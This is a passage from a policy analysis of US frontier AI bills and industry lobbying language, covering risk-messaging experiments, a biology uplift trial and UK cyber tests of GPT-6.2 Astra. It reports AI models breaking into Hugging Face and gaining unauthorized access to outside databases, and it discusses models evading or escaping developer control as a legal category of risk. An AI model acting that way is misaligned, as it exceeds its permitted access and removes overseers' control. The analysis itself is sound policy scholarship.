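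The federal FRONTIER Act began as a longer draft in June 2026. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". When the bill appeared in July, TechNet welcomed it as part of an evolving conversation and described its subject as "national security risks". TechNet did not mention that the bill would require companies to report losses of control.

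The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had also changed his language. In 2023 he blamed science fiction movies for the public's image of AI danger. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he promised that his bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk".

| Bill | Is evading control a pathway? | Strictest provision | How opponents treated the harms |
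|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | No | Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | "Entirely theoretical" |
| RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | No, only something to test for | Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk | "Theoretical", "hypothetical" |
| SB 53 (2025) | Yes | Publish a framework and follow it | CCIA, CalChamber and TechNet accepted that they could happen |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yes | Yearly outside audit | NetChoice and CCIA disputed the audits instead |
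| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Yes | Emergency suspension of a model | TechNet welcomed the bill |

Across the four state bills, the "science fiction" complaint tracked how strict the duties were, not how the bills defined catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act is an exception, since it would let the government suspend a model. It would also override state laws on catastrophic risk, a change the industry badly wanted.

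Lobbyists wrote all of these letters, and they choose the arguments they think will work. If NetChoice stopped calling the harms theoretical, it may have done so only because it saw that legislators no longer agreed.

### Experiments on how people respond to AI risk

Experiments can separate the effects of wording from the effects of events because the researcher controls what each participant reads. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about different risks.

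People worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms. Hoes summarized the result on social media by saying that people put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objected strongly to that phrase but accepted the finding. Gilardi was more diplomatic in the University of Zurich's press release, saying the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

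The experiments bear on Representative Lofgren's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 favored hypothetical risks over demonstrable ones. If she worried that talk of extinction makes the public forget about deepfakes, they are good evidence against that. They are less useful for judging Wiener's strategy. They suggest that a politician who wants to sound relevant should not lead with extinction, but the more popular alternatives were bias and job losses, and a released pathogen, like extinction, is not an immediate harm in the way those are.

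Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the Seismic Foundation, a group that works on public engagement with AI, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized people for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see themselves in the story. When they tested messages on respondents, they found that concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. People might find it easier to see themselves as victims of a power grid attack than of extinction, but many would probably find it just as hard to see themselves as victims of an engineered virus.

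Neither study was designed to compare misuse with rogue AI, which is the comparison that matters for the legal definitions. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two random groups versions of a bill with the same duties, penalties and casualty threshold. In one version the model helps a terrorist make a weapon, and in the other it escapes from its developer. Researchers would then ask participants how realistic the danger seems and whether they support the bill. Legislative staff would be better participants than the general public, since they read bills for a living and lobbyists write to them, but it would be hard to recruit enough of them.

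### Whether the weapons were less speculative

Defining catastrophe in terms of weapons instead of rogue AI helps only if there is better evidence for the weapons risk. The most direct evidence so far on biological weapons, the example lawmakers use most, is mixed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks modeled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instructions on how to do the work. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of the time without the usual safety filters.

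The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. More participants with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), though this could also be due to chance (P = 0.059). They also tended to get further through the steps of each task before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

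The trial does not show that AI is useless to novices, because so few people in it finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. A second analysis, which Hong and colleagues added after the fact, pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the core sequence by about a third, with a wide margin of error on both sides. In a group of 100 novices, that would mean about nine successes instead of seven. A defender of the laws could say that even two more people able to build a virus is too many, while a critic could reply that the true increase might easily be zero.

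The trial made nearly the same comparison with a "baseline risk" that the Romney bill of December 2024 would have required. Under that bill, officials would have had little basis for blocking the models of mid-2025. The trial ran while California's legislature was debating SB 53, so the weapon Wiener kept citing was still mostly a forecast for the AI of that summer. Newer models may do better, and Hong and colleagues call for more tests in real laboratories.

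The evidence about hacking is much stronger. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had built to be secure, with no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

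The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version against a company with a competent security team would have a harder time. But other tests show a similar jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

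GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the Zero Energy network, a hard laboratory test, but it was one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a real company, in July. A model that fails such a test is not necessarily harmless outside the laboratory.

In hacking, unlike biology, the model can do all the work itself. In the biology trial, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents, and an inexperienced person then had to do the physical work. A hacking agent has no physical work to do, and its mistakes matter little because it can try again in seconds. It also doesn't need a person to direct it, so the evidence is hard to treat as evidence of misuse risk alone. A test of whether a model can break into a network unaided measures both what a criminal could do with the model and what the model could do if it escaped human control.

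*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, complicates the view that misuse was the realistic risk and loss of control the fanciful one. It states that risks which used to be hypothetical "have become serious, documented concerns", and gives as examples models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and models that gained unauthorized access to outside databases. That passage does not mention biological weapons. Dean Ball, who had attacked SB 1047 as the project of people preoccupied with AI doom, was on the report's advisory group.

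### From "safety" to "security"

The British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies in 2025. On February 14 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes like fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as those from hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Newsom and Lofgren had both used the word "demonstrable" when they opposed SB 1047.

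These lists closely resemble the ones in the state laws, and neither gives loss of control a prominent place. But the renamings had little to do with science fiction and were a response to political disputes over speech, bias and regulation. The British government expressly dropped bias and speech as subjects, and Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation. A few days before the British announcement, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety. By then many American conservatives associated "safety" with content moderation and with the Biden administration.

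The British institute's work also changed less than its new name might suggest. Kyle said it would not change, and in July 2025 the institute helped launch a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, i.e., getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The team that ran the Zero Energy test is called "Cyber and Autonomous Systems". Under the name "security", the institute could continue research on both loss of control and misuse.

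### Other reasons the later bills did better

The later state bills passed by wider margins than SB 1047, but those margins are a poor measure of how seriously legislators took the danger. Andrews reports in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that New York's Senate passed the original RAISE Act almost unanimously in June 2025. That bill was as strict as SB 1047 in many ways, and the main obstacle in both New York and California was the governor.

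Governor Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act are the closest thing to a natural experiment. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), her office replaced the original text with a near copy of SB 53. That weakened the duties but added the control clause. If industry had objected mainly to the science fiction, it should have disliked the added clause, but there is no sign that it did. Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology lobby, called the alignment with California "a positive step". In Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, sources said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and one saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto".

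The support of AI companies also mattered, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the lighter duties. Anthropic supported SB 53 largely because of what the bill no longer required, telling California's legislators that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". In Illinois, Anthropic and Senate Republicans were among those who requested the final amendments, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, and one of these made clear that the bill created no civil liability. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the result, so groups like NetChoice opposed it without the two best-known developers. It is hard for a trade group to call a danger imaginary when the companies that build the product are testing for it.

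The 2026 incidents came too late to explain any of the state laws. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, about two weeks after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act and long after the California and New York votes. Legislators in those states had laboratory results, expert reports and a few smaller cases. The incidents had more influence on the federal debate, but it is too early to say how much they helped the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but no action since the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

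The best evidence that wording mattered comes from Akerman, a law firm with no obvious stake in the argument. In a client alert written before the Illinois act became law, the firm called the bill "intentionally modest" and wrote that it "concerns risks that are difficult to argue should go unregulated". Its example was AI that helps somebody build a weapon of mass destruction. The same claim would have been harder to make about a model evading its developer's control, which the bill also covers. Most public descriptions of these laws also lead with weapons and mention evasion of control late or not at all. The weapons may therefore have helped the control clause become law by drawing attention away from it, rather than by making loss of control sound plausible.
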